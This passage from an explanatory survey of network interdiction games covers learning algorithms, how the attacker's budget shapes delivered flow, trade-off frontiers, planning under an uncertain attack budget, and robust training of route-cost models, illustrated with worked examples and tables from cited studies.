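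On synthetic and real networks, the resulting flows delivered more after attacks than flows from four simpler methods, including the approximation by Bertsimas and colleagues that caps the flow on every edge. That approximation was designed for a planner who cannot use spare capacity, so this comparison tests it outside its intended setting. Ghosh and Jaillet's method loses its guarantee when it relies on the heuristics. If the heuristics miss the worst attack, the planner may stop too early with a flow that looks safer than it is.

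### Learning from repeated play

The players can also approach optimal strategies by playing the game repeatedly, without solving a restricted game in each round. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. These averages converge to optimal strategies in every finite zero-sum game, but how quickly they do so in general is a long-standing open question.

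Multiplicative-weights learning has a proven convergence rate. Each player gives every pure strategy a weight and, after each round, multiplies it by e^(−η × cost), where η is a small positive number. The player then chooses strategies with probabilities proportional to their weights. In the three-route game, suppose the planner starts with equal weights and the attacker attacks route 1, so the routes cost 7, 2 and 4. With η = 0.1, the planner's new probabilities are 25%, 41% and 34%.

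Researchers call this no-regret learning because, over many rounds, the player's average loss comes close to that of the best single strategy in hindsight. If both players learn this way, their average strategies approach optimal ones.

Nobody can store a weight for each of 10²⁴ plans. But a player can get exactly the same probabilities by subtracting random noise of a certain kind, from the Gumbel distribution, from each strategy's total cost and choosing the lowest result. Dziwoki and Horčík use this to analyse fictitious play with noise. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the larger strategy set has n members, the gap is at most ε, with probability at least one half, after

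((2 + √(2 ln n))/ε)² rounds.

If a run fails, the players start again, so they need at most two runs on average. For a gap of 0.01, the formula gives about 121,000 rounds with three strategies and 1.6 million with 10²⁴. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of strategies, but ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds. Double oracle solved the three-route game exactly in five rounds.

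These are worst-case guarantees, and learning can be much faster on particular games. Other methods, such as Mirror Prox, have a guaranteed gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, so ten times the accuracy takes only ten times as many rounds. Such methods suit games that are too large for a linear program but small enough to update every strategy.

On a real map, most routes can't be given their own noise, so the noise has to go on the edges. Paths that share an edge then share its noise, so the proof for independent noise no longer applies. Double oracle avoids this problem and gives bounds on the game's value in every round, as long as the best-response problems can be solved exactly.

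## How the attacker's budget changes the result

The algorithms in the previous sections take the attacker's budget as given. Planners rarely know this budget, and attackers may not know it far in advance, so both need to see how the delivery changes as the budget grows.

### Counting edges and adding up costs

An attacker with a budget of k edges removes the k largest edges of the chosen cut. With unequal removal costs, the choice becomes the knapsack problem described earlier, and one more unit of budget can change the whole attack. Suppose three parallel roads lead from the source to the sink. One carries 7 tons and costs 3 to remove, while the other two carry 4 tons and cost 2 each. An attacker with a budget of 3 does best by removing the 7-ton road, but with a budget of 4 it does better to leave that road and remove the other two, which cuts the flow by 8 tons.

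| Budget | Best attack | Tons left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | None | 15 |
| 2 | One 4-ton road | 11 |
| 3 | The 7-ton road | 8 |
| 4 | Both 4-ton roads | 7 |
| 5 or 6 | The 7-ton road and one 4-ton road | 4 |
| 7 | All three | 0 |

An attacker with 4 units leaves alone the large road that an attacker with 3 units would remove. If the units arrive in instalments, an attacker who has already spent 3 on that road can do nothing with the fourth.

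A single run of dynamic programming produces this whole table. In *Contested Route Planning*, Černý and colleagues note that the attacker's best response, a knapsack problem, could be computed in polynomial time if the attacker were allowed to attack part of an edge.

### Delivery as the budget grows

A larger budget never helps the planner, because the attacker can leave the extra unspent. The delivery reaches zero once the attacker can afford the cheapest cut, meaning the one that costs least to remove. On the network with six roads of capacity 1 and three unlimited bridges, where every edge costs 1, the curve looks like this:

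| Budget | Tons left by the best fixed attack | Tons left by the best randomized attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ■■■■■■ 6 | ■■■■■■ 6 |
| 1 | ■■■■■ 5 | ■■■■ 4 |
| 2 | ■■■■ 4 | ■■ 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

With fixed attacks, the first two units of budget destroy 1 ton each, and adding a third destroys the remaining 4 because the attacker can then switch from roads to all three bridges. Under the randomized attack with a budget of k units, each bridge survives with probability 1 − k/3, so each unit destroys 2 tons on average.

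Even when the attacker randomizes, a unit of budget can do more damage than the one before it. If a highway of capacity 6 runs beside the roads, the best randomized attacks with budgets of 0, 1, 2 and 3 leave 12, 6, 4 and 0 tons, so the third unit does more damage than the second. This can't happen if the budget has to hold only on average, because the attacker can always mix attacks that use less than the budget with attacks that use more. With an average budget of 2, for example, the earlier coin toss between the highway and all three bridges leaves 3 tons instead of 4.

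Allowing partial damage doesn't guarantee a smooth curve of maximum flow against budget. *Bi-Objective Approach to Parametric Max-Flow Interdiction* (Wirschem, Bochkarev and Ruzika, April 2026) studies an attacker who spends budget on each ton of capacity removed and can reduce each edge only up to a limit. It shows that the curve falls in straight segments but is in general neither convex nor concave.

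A single route with two edges shows how the bends arise. The first edge carries 3 tons and the attacker cannot damage it. The second carries 5 tons, and each ton of capacity removed costs 1 unit of budget. The first 2 units achieve nothing, because the second edge can still carry 3 tons. Each of the next 3 units stops one ton. With many such routes side by side, choosing which ones to attack is again like a knapsack problem. Wirschem and colleagues prove that on a network of n two-edge routes, the number of bends can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, even if every ton costs the same to remove.

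### The trade-off frontier

Royset and Wood compute the best fixed attack for every budget at once. Their method is meant for a commander who must plan before knowing what resources will be available, or who wants to weigh the damage against the resources it requires. An attack is Pareto-optimal if any attack that uses fewer resources leaves more flow, and any attack that leaves less flow uses more resources. The Pareto-optimal attacks form the trade-off frontier. In the example with three parallel roads, an attack that uses 6 units is not on the frontier because 5 units are enough to leave the same 4 tons.

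The method builds on the Lagrangian relaxation described earlier, in which the attacker pays a price of λ tons for each unit of removal cost and a minimum-cut calculation finds the attack with the lowest sum of remaining flow and charges. The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with a price so low that every edge is worth removing. The minimum cut is then the cheapest cut, and its cost is the smallest budget that stops all flow.
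2. Raise the price gradually until no edge is worth removing. Each attack found on the way is the best one for exactly the amount it spends.
3. For each budget that step 2 skipped, take the nearest solved budgets on either side. Try a price equal to the slope between them, in tons per unit of budget.
4. For the budgets that remain, search through the cuts. The best attack for the next smaller budget is still affordable, so it provides a starting point.

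The last step is necessary because some points on the frontier can't be found with any value of λ. On the network with roads and bridges, doing nothing scores 6, removing one road scores 5 + λ, removing two roads scores 4 + 2λ, and removing all three bridges scores 3λ. Removing the bridges has the lowest score when λ is below 2, and doing nothing has the lowest when λ is above 2. Removing one or two roads, the best attacks for budgets of 1 and 2, never has the lowest score. Royset and Wood also found a nonconvex frontier for a grid of 20 by 40 nodes.

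Accepting a slightly worse attack can avoid most of this search. On one road problem, allowing an error of 5% instead of 1% reduced the average number of cuts searched per budget from 959 to 2 and the total time from 8.5 seconds to 0.7.

### When the planner has a budget too

Planners also have limited budgets. *Budgeted Adversarial Network Resource Utilization Games* (Zhang and Kapoor, 2022) studies parallel routes that differ in how much they cost the planner to use and the attacker to attack. The planner must send one ton in total. The attacker can pay a fraction of the price of attacking an edge to capture the same fraction of its flow.

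A planner must send one ton over two routes, which cost 1 and 3 per ton to use. Each route costs 1 to attack completely, and the attacker has a budget of 1. With a budget of 2, the planner sends half a ton by each route and loses half a ton. With a budget of 1.5, the planner has to send three quarters of a ton by the cheaper route. The attacker spends the whole budget on that route, and only a quarter of a ton arrives. With a budget of 1, the planner can use only the cheaper route, and nothing arrives. Halving the planner's budget from 2 to 1 thus does as much harm as doubling the attacker's, which would let the attacker destroy both routes.

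Zhang and Kapoor study general networks, limiting only the attacker's budget and ignoring capacities. If the cheapest cut costs c*, an attacker with budget B captures a share B/c* of the goods, or all of them once B reaches c*. Up to that point, the share grows linearly with the budget, as it did for randomized attacks on the three bridges. As in Washburn and Wood's game, a maximum flow gives the planner's strategy and a minimum cut gives the attacker's, but both are computed using the attack costs as capacities.

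With two shippers, the line can bend. Suppose it costs 5 to cut off the first shipper, 8 to cut off the second and 11 to cut off both. The attacker spends the first 5 units on the first shipper, capturing a fifth of that shipper's goods with each. Every further unit captures only a sixth of the second shipper's goods, so a budget of 8 captures everything from the first and half from the second. (The printed example gives the budget as 7, but the attack it lists costs 8.)

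### Budget and deadline together

A deadline can also change what a given budget achieves. *Contested Logistics* varies the deadline and the budget together on two of its random 5-by-5 grids with unequal attack costs. Each of the two destinations needs 3 packages of type A and 2 of type B. One truck's home corner stocks 4 of A and 1 of B, the other's stocks 1 of A and 3 of B, and the centre stocks 1 of each. A truck that drives straight from its own corner can therefore meet at most half of a destination's demand.

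If no links are missing, the direct trip takes four steps and any other route takes at least six. With a deadline of four or five steps, a truck has only one way to reach each destination, and a single removal can block it. With more time, trucks can take detours and make second trips. A short deadline helps the attacker for the same reason as in the earlier two-route example, where the slower route could not meet a four-hour deadline.

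On the first grid, an attacker with a budget of 4 can cut the trucks off completely, and extra time then no longer helps them. On the second, the attacker needs a larger budget to do much damage. The paper presents these two grids as typical cases and shows the values only as shaded maps, so the experiment doesn't establish how many extra hours would offset each additional unit of budget.

### Preparing for the wrong budget

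*Contested Logistics* also tests plans against attackers with a different budget from the one the planner expected. These are the average payoffs on the 17-node map:

| Attacker's true budget | Planner expects 0 | Planner expects 1 | Planner expects 2 | Planner expects 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.44 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

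If the attacker's true budget is 2, a planner who prepares for a budget of 3 loses only 0.05, while one who ignores the attacker loses everything. The paper concludes that underestimating the attacker is much more harmful than overestimating it.

Any attack possible with a smaller budget is also possible with a larger one, so a plan's guarantee against one budget also holds against every smaller budget. On this map, a plan prepared for a budget of 3 yields at least 0.89 whenever the attacker's budget is 3 or less. If the attacker's budget is larger than the planner assumed, the guarantee no longer applies.

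But the floor can be low. On the map of southern Britain, a planner who prepares for two removals scores 23.3 if there is no attacker, more than a quarter below the 31.7 scored by one who expects none. If the assumed budget covers a whole cut, the floor is zero and every plan counts as optimal, so the model gives no guidance. On the roads and bridges, this happens when the planner expects three removals. Sending all 6 tons over one bridge then counts as optimal, even though an attacker with a single removal could stop all of it and the best plan against one removal would save 4 tons.

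The route-planning experiments fit the claim less well. Černý and colleagues report how often the vehicle gets through, here for a true budget of 3:

| Trip | Planner expects 3 | Planner expects 6 | Planner expects 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California, short | 85% | 57% | 55% |
| Southern California, long | 38% | 35% | 41% |
| Eastern Ukraine | 89% | 74% | 78% |

On the short Californian trip, overestimating the budget reduces the chance of getting through by a third, almost as much as underestimating it. On the Ukrainian trip, it does slightly more harm. The 85% figure may be too high, because the paper's table of how often the vehicle meets each kind of attack implies about 75%. If so, preparing for a budget of 6 would reduce the chance on the Californian trip by about a quarter rather than a third.

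These tables show throughput, the chance of getting through, but the planner in the game minimizes travel costs plus penalties. On the long trip, a planner who expects a budget of 2 gets through 50% of the time against a true budget of 3, more often than the planner who expects 3. This could not happen if the plans were optimal for throughput.

Two vehicles can have the same expected penalty but different chances of survival. A vehicle certain to meet one attacked bridge has an expected penalty of 3 and a 50% chance of surviving. A vehicle with an even chance of meeting two attacked bridges or none has the same expected penalty but a 62.5% chance of surviving.

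The attack costs in this study also change with the budget. Before rounding, an edge halfway up the cost scale costs about 2 units when the budget is 1 and about 4.5 when it is 6. A slightly larger budget may therefore fail to cover an attack that a smaller one could. These changes don't explain the drop to 57%, because no edge's cost rises by more than about 70% before rounding when the budget doubles from 3 to 6. An attacker with a budget of 6 can still carry out every attack that was possible with 3.

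Overestimating the attacker's budget therefore guarantees only a minimum value for the payoff that the planner optimized. A planner who cares mainly about getting vehicles through should use survival as the payoff before relying on this advice.

### Planning for several budgets

A planner who can attach probabilities to the possible budgets can choose the plan with the best average. Another approach is to minimize the largest regret, which is the shortfall from what the planner would have got by knowing the true budget. Applied to the four plans for the 17-node map, the two rules give different answers:

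| Budget the planner expects | Average payoff if all four budgets are equally likely | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.28 |

The average favours preparing for 3, while regret narrowly favours preparing for 2. The probabilities matter too. If the attacker has either no budget or a budget of 3, preparing for 1 gives a better average than preparing for 3 once the chance of no attack exceeds about 65%. (Lunday and Sherali also use the word "regret", but for the combined objective described earlier.)

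A plan designed for the whole range of budgets might do better than any of these four. To find one, the planner can treat the budget as a random draw that only the attacker sees. The game is still zero-sum, and a double oracle can solve it by computing the attacker's best response under each possible budget in every round.

Sensitivity analysis shows how accurately the planner needs to know the budget. In the theft game of Matuschke and colleagues, where the attacker steals goods at a price per ton, one plan in the earlier example delivered 12 − B tons against a budget of B, and the other delivered 6 − B/3. These amounts are equal at B = 9, so the planner only has to judge whether the budget is above or below 9. Their linear program allows the same kind of comparison on any network, because trying each edge's theft cost in turn produces a set of plans that includes the best one for every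 budget.

Attackers may also be unsure how much flow each arc can carry and how much of their budget removing it will use. *Robust Maximum Flow Network Interdiction Considering Uncertainties in Arc Capacity* (2024) looks for attacks that still work well under both uncertainties.

### When the router misjudges the edges

A planner who sees the attack may still respond badly if their information about the network is wrong. In *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games*, Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026) study a traveller who wants the lowest-cost route but must use a machine-learning model to estimate each edge's cost from indirect data. The attacker adds a delay to as many edges as the budget allows, and the traveller sees these delays before choosing a route. The attacker knows both the true costs and the traveller's estimates, and can exploit errors in the estimates.

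One way to train the model is to make its cost estimates as accurate as possible. Decision-focused learning instead trains it to choose good routes, even if the estimates are inaccurate. This often works better when there is no attacker, but it can leave errors that only an attack exposes.

Suppose two routes have travel times of 2 and 4, and the model estimates them as 2 and 10. The model picks the faster route, so training has no error to correct. If the attacker adds a delay of 3 to the first route, the true times become 5 and 4, but the estimates become 5 and 10. The traveller stays on the first route and takes 1 unit longer than necessary. Once an attacker can add delays, the traveller needs to know how much faster one route is, as well as which one is faster.

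Hartmann and Naghizadeh's remedy is to add attacks to the training examples, choosing either random attacks or the most damaging ones. They tested it with an attack budget of five edges on a 40-edge grid and on the road network of Anaheim, California, which has 914 edges. The edge costs were synthetic, and each result comes from five simulations. They measured the percentage by which the cost of the traveller's route exceeded that of the best available route.

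On the grid, when the edge costs depended on the data in a way too complex for the model to learn fully, ordinary decision-focused learning did about 13 percentage points worse under attack than training for accuracy. Training with random attacks did 3 points better than training for accuracy, and training with the most damaging attacks did 6 points better. In the most complex case on the Anaheim network, these advantages grew to 110 and 150 points. Random attacks rarely hit the important edges in a network that large, so training with the most damaging attacks helped more.

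In a simpler case on the Anaheim network, however, training for accuracy worked better under attack than all the other methods. Adding attacks to the training is therefore most useful when the model cannot learn the true costs well. If it can, the traveller may do better with the most accurate cost estimates.
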